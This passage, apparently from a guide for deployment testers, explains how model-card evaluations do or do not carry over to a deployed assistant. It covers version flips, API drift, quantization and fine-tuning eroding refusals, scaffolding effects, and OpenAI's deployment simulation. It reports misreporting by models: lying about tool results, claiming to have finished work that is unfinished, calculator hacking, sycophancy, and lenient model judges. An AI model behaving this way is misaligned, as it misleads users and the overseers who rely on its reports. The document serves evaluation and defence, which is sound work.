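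The airline's conversations resemble a new benchmark more than a familiar task, so 0.75 is the most relevant of the three figures, though it may be optimistic. At 0.75, the forecast would put about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. That could still help a tester who has 200 draft conversations and time to run 50. The tester might not need all the scales, because the researchers found that six of them predicted about as well as the full set.

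Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline on new benchmarks to gaps in their collection, which has few questions with certain combinations of demands and few that are extremely hard. The shortage of extremely hard questions will have become more serious since, because the strongest of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, already got 84% right, and a current model would probably leave even fewer failures to learn from. The collection also has only about 300 questions that test insight into other people, which is what an airline most needs it to test. And it consists of written questions with a known answer, whereas a customer can argue for ten messages and ask the assistant to change a booking along the way.

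### Tendencies and workplace tasks

A more basic problem is that some failures have nothing to do with ability. An assistant may be able to state the fare rules correctly and still promise an insistent passenger a refund that they forbid. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such tendencies, which it calls *propensities*. In the original method, more ability is never a disadvantage, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, an assistant can be too ready or too reluctant to grant refunds.

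They therefore give each question a band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A model is likely to succeed if its propensity θ lies inside the band:

P(success) = A × S(a(θ − l)) × S(a(u − θ))

S is the same S-shaped curve as before, and A is a constant that makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the band. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to pick the pot with more money in it but is also biased towards red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias does, so the band is wider.

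The researchers measured four propensities, including caution about risk and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They added ratings for three of these to the ability ratings to predict the results of 12 models on six existing benchmarks. On benchmarks left out of the training, AUROC rose by 0.019, and 10 of the 12 models improved. This is a real but small improvement, equivalent to putting about two more pairs in every hundred in the right order. There was no clear gain on benchmarks included in the training. Giving way to pressure was not one of the four propensities, so these ratings can't yet help predict how a model would respond to the airline's insistent passenger.

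In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) start instead with the tasks people do at work. They took 410 employees' answers about which mental capabilities their main tasks depend on and compared them with the measured capabilities of six models from Google and OpenAI. They used their own list of 18 capabilities rather than ADeLe's. They dropped two because the ratings of the questions by two language models differed too much on them, and merged the rest into eight groups. One of the dropped capabilities was attention and inhibitory control, which an assistant may need when a customer keeps pressuring it.

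The method can apply to individual duties. At one company, the researchers had an experienced customer-service employee rate the capabilities needed for duties such as telling customers about their rights. An airline could do the same for refunds and rebooking, and its tester would at least have a list of the capabilities each duty requires.

The suitability scores are less useful for choosing tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 kinds of work activity, and the scores varied much more between models than between activities. Each score is also an average, so a strength can offset a weakness. On the researchers' scale, the six models averaged 5.6 for general knowledge and 0.3 for keeping track of objects that are out of sight. Weighting the two equally would give an average of about 2.9, which would hide the weakness just as a benchmark total does.

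Prunty and colleagues say that the scores rank models and are not probabilities of success, and that they have not yet checked the scores against real work. They also tested models without the tools and memory that a deployed assistant may have. A booking system that shows the customer's current itinerary in every message would leave the model much less to remember, so the airline's assistant could handle a long rebooking well even if its model had a low memory score.

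## Whether a weakness carries over to the version and setup in use

Suppose a second organisation runs the developer's Portuguese test and finds a similar gap. The tester can now trust the result, but only for the model those two organisations ran. Premise 4, that the weakness carries over to the airline's assistant, could still be false because the airline's model has different weights or because of how the airline configured it.

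### How members of a family differ

Two models from one family can differ in size, version, fine-tuning, checkpoint, safeguards or compression. *Quantization*, a form of compression, stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

Safeguards are the easiest of these six differences to reason about. When Anthropic finds that Mythos 5.1 will repeat a false claim from its system prompt, the tester should expect the same weakness in Fable 5.1. The two models share weights, and Fable's extra safeguards, in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, are unlikely to stop a false claim about refunds. The airline could infer much less about Fable from a finding that Mythos helps with a cyberattack, because Fable's safeguards exist to block that. The safeguards can also add a weakness that Mythos lacks, such as refusing to help the passenger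 who needs to pack virus samples.

The other five differences all involve different weights, so the tester needs evidence about how much a model's failures usually change with them.

### Negative flips

A new version can score higher than the old one and still fail on questions that the old one got right. Each of these is a *negative flip*. Suppose the old and new versions of the airline's model each get 80 out of 100 questions about refunds right:

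| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Old version wrong** | 10 | 10 |

The score hasn't changed, but the two versions disagree on 20% of the questions. Ten are negative flips and ten are positive flips, so they cancel out in the score. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), the paper on image classifiers that defined the measure, divides the negative flips by all the questions, which gives a rate of 10% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the questions that the old version got right, which gives 12.5%. A tester needs to check which definition a published flip rate uses.

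The two versions could each have scored 80% while disagreeing on anywhere from 0 to 40 questions. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) notes that negative flips can't outnumber the new version's errors. The upper limit follows from this, because the new version made 20 errors here.

Comparing the two rows helps in choosing tests. The new version fails half of the questions that the old one failed, but only one in eight of those that the old one got right. A question the old version failed is therefore four times as likely to expose a failure in the new one. But half of the new version's failures are on questions the old version answered correctly, so even a complete list of the old version's failures would not have included them.

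Those numbers are invented, but real updates also produce negative flips. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of small open-weight models in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points in the five ordinary updates. On one set of coding problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. On a general knowledge question about the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

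On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, the old version's low confidence predicted the flips fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.84. On the coding problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, which is little better than guessing and sometimes worse. Sheng and Lu tried several other signals, and none worked for every task and update. Most of the signals also require access to the model's internals, which the developer of a closed model doesn't give its customers. The airline's tester will therefore have to rerun the tests on the new version.

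All of these models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off explicit reasoning, so the largest current models may flip less often. But even a small update can introduce weaknesses. *MUSCLE* (2024), an older study of updates within the Llama and Phi families, found more negative flips when the new version's gain in accuracy was smaller. OpenAI also expected the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic to be fairly subtle.

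### Errors that different models share

Although versions of one model can disagree this much, models from different developers make surprisingly similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. With three wrong answers to choose from, random choices would have agreed only a third of the time. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices.

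Having the same developer raised the agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points on the Stanford ones. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on the Hugging Face questions, so two otherwise average models with the same developer and architecture would agree on about 54% of their shared errors there. Even two with different origins would agree on about 40%.

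Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The models in that study are now old, and the trend may since have continued or levelled off. More recently, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Surprising events make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, but that should raise the correlation among humans too.

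This gives the tester a reason to read rival developers' cards. If a rival developer reports that its model invents airport transfer times, the airline's model may well do the same. But the evidence for this is indirect. Kim and colleagues started from questions that both models had failed, so their 60% isn't the chance that a second model fails a question the first one failed.

Marking 200 refund conversations by hand is tedious, and another language model could do it in minutes, but shared errors can affect its marks too. In the same study, models used as judges gave credit for wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They overstated the accuracy of weaker models, sometimes by a lot when both came from the same developer. The tester should mark a sample of the conversations by hand and compare those marks with the model's.

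### Changes behind the same model name

A model can also change without getting a new name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that developers update weights, safety policies and the software that serves the model while customers keep sending requests to the same address.

In the best-known example, the share of GPT-4's code that would run as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. This measure is strict, since correct code fails if the model wraps it in extra formatting. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who reported that result, also asked the same version the same questions twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the two sets of answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. So if this month's answers differ from last month's on 5% of questions, the model may not have changed.

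The same paper describes a more recent example that involves behaviour rather than coding. In a 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at an updated version, which could explain the change, but customers would not have seen a new name that prompted them to retest.

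Choosing a fixed, dated version should help, but it may not be enough. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's answers in June and August under a fixed checkpoint. One part of the measured bias had halved, a related part had not changed, and the model had begun refusing two questions about veterinary matters. A single overall score could have missed all of this. The paper attributes the changes to the system that serves the model, which the customer cannot hold constant even when the weights are fixed.

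Another case is much weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect in a date-stamped version of GPT-4o that was present in all eight runs in May and exactly zero in all eight in June. The researchers checked their protocol and concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the test software might also produce an exact zero every time.

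Somebody happened to notice each of these cases. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) instead monitored 189 API endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) every hour for more than four months. It tracked the probabilities that a model assigns to its next token, which can reveal a change too small to notice in the text. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of those monitored. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and keep it unchanged, but a customer who rents it from a hosting company depends on that company to do so. One hosting company, Nebius AI, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly but couldn't share details.

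Most of the endpoints showed no change, so the airline's tester shouldn't assume the model changes every week. A simple precaution is to choose 50 varied conversations, run them twice on the first day to see how often the assistant's answers differ, and run them again at the end of the two weeks. If 4% of the answers differ between the two first-day runs but 20% differ between the first day and the last, some of the first week's results may already be out of date.

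### Compressed and fine-tuned copies

A compressed copy of a model can get the same score as the original but answer many questions differently. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarises the evidence, which goes back to work by Dutta and colleagues. They showed that when accuracy stays the same, many answers can still change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A later study measured these changes across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. Another found that 4-bit compression did the most damage on questions where the uncompressed model was already unsure.

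Ordinary scores are a particularly poor guide to how a compressed model handles harmful requests. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), 4-bit compression lowered one Qwen2.5 version's score on a medical knowledge test by only 1.7%, the smallest drop of any model in the study. But the same model's rate of refusing harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%, the largest drop, which means it no longer refused about one in six of the requests that the full model would have refused. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports ten similar cases in which quality looked acceptable but refusals had become much worse. A second language model, acting as judge, confirmed all ten.

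*Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier findings that compression can strengthen a model's refusals as well as weaken them, and that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes leaves a model as trustworthy as before or slightly more so. If the airline rents an open-weight model, its tester should ask the hosting company how many bits its copy uses. A compressed copy might answer questions it ought to refuse, or refuse harmless ones from passengers, and the tester can't tell which from the original model's card.

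Fine-tuning has a similar effect, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work in which training a Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics problems weakened its safety behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples can cause severe damage. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take spoken input, and the rate at which they complied with harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87%. That worst case came from specially selected training examples, so an airline that trained on ordinary customer conversations should expect a smaller effect. It should still rerun the safety tests, because screening the conversations for offensive content wouldn't prevent the damage.

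There are also far more fine-tuned models than anyone has tested. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models on Hugging Face that other people had made from four small models.

### Recipe cards

Even a careful model card for a fine-tuned model usually describes only one training run. Repeating the same training gives a different model, because chance affects things such as the order of the examples. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) use the term *model recipe* for everything else that determines the result, namely the base model, the data, the procedure and the software. A released checkpoint is one sample from a recipe. An airline that retrains its model every month on new conversations gets a new sample each time, strictly speaking from a new recipe, because the data have changed.

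In October 2026, Choi and colleagues surveyed 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face: the 100 most downloaded and 200 chosen at random from the rest of the top 5,000. Four had no model card. Of the remaining cards, only three reported results from more than one training run, and none gave the probability that a run fails. In the random group, 65% of the cards listed the training settings and 56% gave the random seed, usually the software's default of 42. A reader could use these details to repeat the training closely, but wouldn't know how likely it was to work.

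A training recipe can fail fairly often. Choi and colleagues trained models to detect invented answers, using 36 recipes and 59 runs of each. With one recipe, most runs scored about 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but about one run in five fell below the required score, and several were close to chance. A detector from a failed run may never flag an answer, which looks the same as having no invented answers to flag. If the airline used such a detector to check its assistant's answers, it might be weeks before anyone noticed the failure.

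According to two of the cards, the released model was the best of three runs. If one run in five fails, all three will fail less than 1% of the time, so the publisher will nearly always have a good model to release. A customer who runs the recipe once still has a 20% chance of getting a bad model.

Choi and colleagues propose adding a *recipe card* to the model card. It would list the score a run has to reach, the failure rate somebody has agreed to accept, the number of runs (including discarded ones) and the number that fell short. It would also include an upper bound on the failure rate, calculated from these figures. To support a claim that at most 5% of runs fail, with the usual 95% confidence, a publisher would need 59 runs without a failure. That many runs would be affordable for a small detector but probably not for a large assistant, so an airline that fine-tunes a large model will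 have to test each new version before customers use it.

### Six models in four set-ups

The second half of premise 4 concerns everything around the weights. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is probably the most direct test of it that the airline's tester will find. Gringras gave the same models the same questions with and without scaffolds, and he registered his main hypotheses in advance.

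The six models were DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all as their developers or hosting companies served them in February 2026. Gringras used four benchmarks, each with its own definition of a safe answer:

- **BBQ** tests for social bias, often with questions that the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer.
- **TruthfulQA** tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
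- **XSTest and OR-Bench**, which he combined, test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful.
- **A sycophancy test** from Anthropic presents a user with strong opinions and checks whether the model sides with them.

Each model answered the questions in four configurations. The first was a direct call with no scaffold. In *ReAct*, the model alternated between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise. In *map-reduce*, the model split the question into parts, answered each separately and combined the answers. An airline might use map-reduce for a long complaint, with one call to work out the length of the delay, another to look up the fare class and a third to write the reply.

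Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of the answers he excluded were sycophancy test answers that he had requested from Gemini 3 Pro but that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The airline could also receive answers from a version it didn't request, so its tester should check which version answered.

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating a difference as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

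The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with map-reduce (points) | Resisted sycophancy, direct | Change with map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | No data | No data |
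| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | +18.8 |

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the five models' average score by only 0.4 points, but on the same questions Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 rose by 18.8. Opus resisted the user's opinion more than four times as often as Llama with direct calls, but the two were nearly level with map-reduce. An airline that had chosen Opus for its better score would have lost most of that advantage by using it with map-reduce.

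The other two scaffolds had small effects on average, but the multi-agent scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer. Gringras got a similar effect when he kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. Mild instructions moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. Instructions to look aggressively for bias lowered it for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral, and the models more often replied that they couldn't tell even when the passage gave the answer. If the airline adds a second model to look for false promises, its tester should check that the assistant still confirms refunds that passengers are owed.

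### What the missing answer options explain

The losses from map-reduce may not mean that the models became less safe. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when a model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. For example, a question in the style of BBQ might read "A pilot and a passenger arrived late. Which of them had overslept?" The options are the pilot, the passenger and "not enough information", which is the safe answer. A call that receives only "Who had overslept?" is not given that option. The final call receives the full question and its options, but it also receives the earlier answers.

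Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold. The answer options appeared in the input to the first step in 75 cases, but they reached the separate calls in at most 4%. He then put the options back into every call for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, with an instruction to consider them. Opus gave 186 safe answers with this change, compared with 157 under the original map-reduce and 189 when asked directly. The change recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4, which had lost 7.5 points on these questions. Missing options therefore explain a good deal of the loss, though the new instruction may have helped too.

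That experiment doesn't explain why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions on the sycophancy test, because Gringras didn't include the test in it. He suggests the difference may come from how the models split up questions. The parts Opus wrote mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for Llama, and both models were sycophantic more often when the parts included such mentions. But he looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and it doesn't show that the mentions caused the sycophancy.

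The format of a question matters even without a scaffold. Gringras took 220 questions and gave five of the models both a multiple-choice and an open-ended version of each:

| Test | Safe or correct, multiple-choice | Safe or correct, open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

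This *format gap* of about 5 to 20 points can change which model looks better. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus in the multiple-choice version (57% against 42%), but less often in the open-ended one (60% against 75%). A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the gap could come from a lenient judge. The open-ended figures are probably more relevant to an airline's assistant, because passengers don't give it lettered options, but neither set of figures comes from conversations like theirs.

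The kind of writing a prompt asks for can matter as much. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (*Position*, 2026) tested one Qwen model for stereotypes about four groups, using several kinds of prompt. The model used stereotyped words more than 5% of the time for every group when it continued a story, but less than 5% of the time for every group when it wrote a memo for a personnel department. An evaluator who used only one of these kinds of prompt could have reported that the model was biased against all four groups or none of them.

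### How far to trust the scaffolding study

*Safety Under Scaffolding* has one author, and no independent researcher appears to have replicated it. Gringras built the software for his tests mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, so he may have unintentionally tuned the prompts and scoring to suit Opus. When he left Opus out of the analysis, the average loss from map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained clear. The sycophancy questions came from an earlier Claude model, which could also have helped or hurt Opus.

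Scoring also accounted for some of the loss. With map-reduce, the scoring program could not find an answer in 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses and counted them as unsafe. Excluding them reduces Opus's loss on those benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points. An earlier version of the paper used keywords to detect refusals. Gringras found that this method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

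The scaffolds were also simpler than those in commercial products. In a small test with DeepSeek, he compared his map-reduce with one from LangChain, a popular toolkit, in which every call sees the original question. On the same 50 questions, his version lost 28 points and LangChain's lost 4. The 7.3 points are an estimate for one way of building map-reduce, so an airline shouldn't subtract them from the scores in a model card.

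These problems don't make it safer to assume that a result carries over. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration separately, and even the small LangChain test supports this, since two scaffolds of the same general type had such different effects. The airline's engineers can give the tester a log of what each call receives. This would show whether the fare rules reach the call that generates the reply to the customer, and whether the filter, unlike the one at DEF CON, works as everyone believes.

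The tester can also find out where a weakness comes from by running the same conversations twice, once through the API with no system prompt and once through a test copy of the assistant. If the model gives in to an insistent passenger only in the assistant, the airline's configuration is probably the cause, and the airline can fix it without the developer's help. If it gives in only without the system prompt, the airline's instructions are probably preventing the behavior, and the tester should repeat the test whenever somebody edits the prompt.

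### Which weaknesses carry over best

It is safest to assume that a weakness carries over when the weights are the same and nothing in the configuration concerns it, as with Fable's tendency to repeat a false refund policy. Gaps in knowledge and ability are the next safest, if the tester treats them as weak subjects rather than as particular failed questions. Models from different developers share many of these errors. Gringras included a control test of factual knowledge about AI, and no scaffold significantly lowered any model's score on it. But under map-reduce, 31% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while the average moved by less than a point. So if a card reports trouble with written rules in Portuguese, the airline's tester should expect trouble in Portuguese but write new questions instead of reusing the ones the developer's model failed. The main exception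 is a gap that one of the airline's tools fills. A model that often gets baggage allowances wrong from memory may do well when it can look them up.

Refusals and sycophancy need to be measured again after almost any change. Compression and fine-tuning can alter refusals while ordinary scores stay much the same, and a scaffold can make refusals more or less appropriate. With a map-reduce scaffold, the share of harmless requests that GPT-5.2 wrongly refused fell from 57% to 37%, but the share of harmful requests that Llama 4 refused also fell, from 94% to 83%. A developer's finding that its model gives in to insistent users is still a good reason to test the airline's assistant for this, but the assistant could do much better or much worse than the developer's model did.

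Known sensitivities also need checking, because the effect of a condition can change in direction as well as size from one model or setup to another. A critic that makes one model less sycophantic may do nothing for another. An instruction to ask for confirmation may work in a developer's test environment but be dropped between two calls in the airline's system. The tester should repeat the card's comparison in the assistant, measuring its behavior with and without the condition.

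Failure rates carry over least well. Even the previous version's rate, which may be a reasonable forecast, was measured with particular weights, prompts and scoring rules. If the card lists a rate of 2% and the airline needs to know whether its assistant stays below 3%, the tester will have to run trials on the assistant.

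## How well published evaluations forecast failures in use

The airline's tester can run trials on a test copy of the assistant to find out whether a weakness has carried over, but the trials don't show how many passengers will run into it. Premise 5 is that a listed weakness shows up in use often enough, or does enough damage when it does, to deserve a test. How far a published result supports this premise depends on the result's *predictive validity*, or how well it forecasts behaviour outside the test.

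A tester might want three different forecasts from a system card:

- **Occurrence:** whether the failure will happen at all
- **Direction:** whether it will become more or less common than it was with the previous model
- **Rate:** how often it will happen

Whether a failure occurs at all depends heavily on traffic. A failure that happens in 5 of every 100,000 replies has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 50,000 replies, but only a 10% chance in 2,000. A busy assistant will eventually show almost any weakness, so direction and rate are more useful than occurrence for choosing tests. ADeLe's ratings can't supply either, because they predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, not how often passengers will ask it.

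### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most direct published test of such forecasts. It analyses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covers the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases of OpenAI's Thinking models, which reason before they answer. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour it tracks, eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as *lying about tools*, in which the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result.

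Their method is deployment simulation, which OpenAI later used for the Astra card. To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, the researchers did the following:

1. They took a random sample of conversations with GPT-5.2 and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. They had GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. They ran an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. They had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the replies using fixed instructions for each category. The share of replies it marked as misbehaviour was the forecast.
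5. After the release, they used the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compared the results.

If the airline did this, the new model would see a real passenger's conversation up to "My flight to Lisbon is cancelled, what now?" and write its own answer. The simulation stops there. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. However, a passenger who argues for ten messages is responding to the old model's answers, and might have argued differently with the new model.

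OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The tests on the earlier releases were retrospective.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses *Challenging Prompts*, a set of evaluations that OpenAI reports in its system cards. The prompts are real ones that led earlier models to misbehave, and they cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. If a new model gives more unsafe answers to them than the previous model did, the method predicts that the behaviour will become more common in use. The other assumes that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model.

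### Forecasting the direction

When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and the card's prompts 54%. These percentages come from only 13 cases, where a case is one category in one change of model. One category, extremism, also has a large effect on the comparison:

| Cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
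| Rate changed at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All changes, large and small | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| The same, without extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

All four models scored perfectly on the card's extremism prompts, so those prompts never predicted a change, and the researchers counted three misses. In use, the rate of extremist content ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. This is a failing of the card, because a test that every model passes can't show which is worse. But these three misses are half of the six by the card's prompts.

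The methods disagreed in only two of the ten remaining cases with a large change, both about help with violent crime. In one, the share of unsafe answers to the card's prompts rose from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 4.1% for GPT-5.1, while the rate in use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000.

Seven right out of ten is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A tester also can't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so the results for all 27 cases better reflect what a tester faces. A worse score in the newest card is a reason to look at that weakness, but only weak evidence that passengers will see more of it.

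### Forecasting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's rate forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

That sounds good, but the simulation did not beat the previous model's rate overall. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the K failures they found in N real replies:

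loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The loss is lower when the forecast gave a higher probability to the observed number of failures. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a lower loss than the other method in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was not lower (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

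Five of the categories show how uneven the forecasts were. Rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work when it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting as fact what its reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
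| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would become about three times as common. That warning would have been useful to an airline, because an assistant with this habit may tell passengers that the booking system has confirmed a change when it hasn't. In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation underpredicted this behavior 21-fold, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

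The overall result depends on a few common behaviours. Without the category for untrue facts, the simulation would have had the smaller average error. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

The simulation estimated rates more accurately than the card's prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the prompt-based estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also found that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better than it was in the comparison with the previous rate.

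Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of the largest errors by running GPT-5.4 on replays of its own conversations, so any difference from the real rates had to come mostly from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main problem was software that differed from the live service, and say they have since fixed it.

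The airline can use the same check. Suppose its assistant made 12 false refund promises in 10,000 real replies last month, but makes only one when the tester replays those conversations in the test copy. The test copy is then a poor imitation of the live service, so its forecasts for a new model will be unreliable. If the tester has no time for a replay, they can count the failures in last month's logs. That failure rate is a surprisingly strong forecast of the new model's rate.

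It is better to use recent logs. In OpenAI's data, the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though system prompt updates may have caused some of the weekly variation.

### Limits of OpenAI's study

All the data came from four models that one developer released within about seven months. The models are older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and the study doesn't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capabilities.

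The researchers also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and all API traffic. The airline's assistant uses the API, so the study excludes the kind of traffic the assistant handles.

Another limit is that the same automated graders marked both the simulated and the real replies. If a grader mistook sarcasm for harassment in both sets, the forecast could match the outcome even though both were wrong. The study therefore measures how well the simulation predicts the graders' verdicts. In the rarest categories, a few mistaken verdicts per 100,000 replies could account for much of the reported rate.

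### Why the percentages in a card aren't rates in use

GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the Challenging Prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In use, however, disallowed sexual content was about eight times as common as disallowed violence (110 against 14 per 100,000 replies), so a tester who ranked the two by the card's percentages would have put them in the wrong order. The model had a perfect score on prompts about non-violent crime, yet the graders found unsafe answers in 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

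This happens because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty. How often a failure happens in use depends on two things:

rate in use = share of conversations with the situation × failure rate in that situation

A card can help only with the second factor, and its figure usually comes from harder cases than most users present. The airline can estimate the first factor from its own logs. If one conversation in 200 includes a passenger demanding a refund they aren't owed, and the model gives in 10% of the time in the developer's test, the estimate is 50 false promises per 100,000 conversations. That is probably too high, because most passengers argue less skilfully than a test designer, but it is still more useful than the 10% figure for deciding whether refunds matter more than baggage.

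Published evaluations can also omit common failures. Challenging Prompts covers none of the four most common misbehaviours in GPT-5.4's traffic, which include lying about tools. Nobody had a test for calculator hacking before it appeared in GPT-5.1, and no release test had tracked sycophancy in GPT-4o. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before release, but they checked this afterwards and for only one fairly common behaviour.

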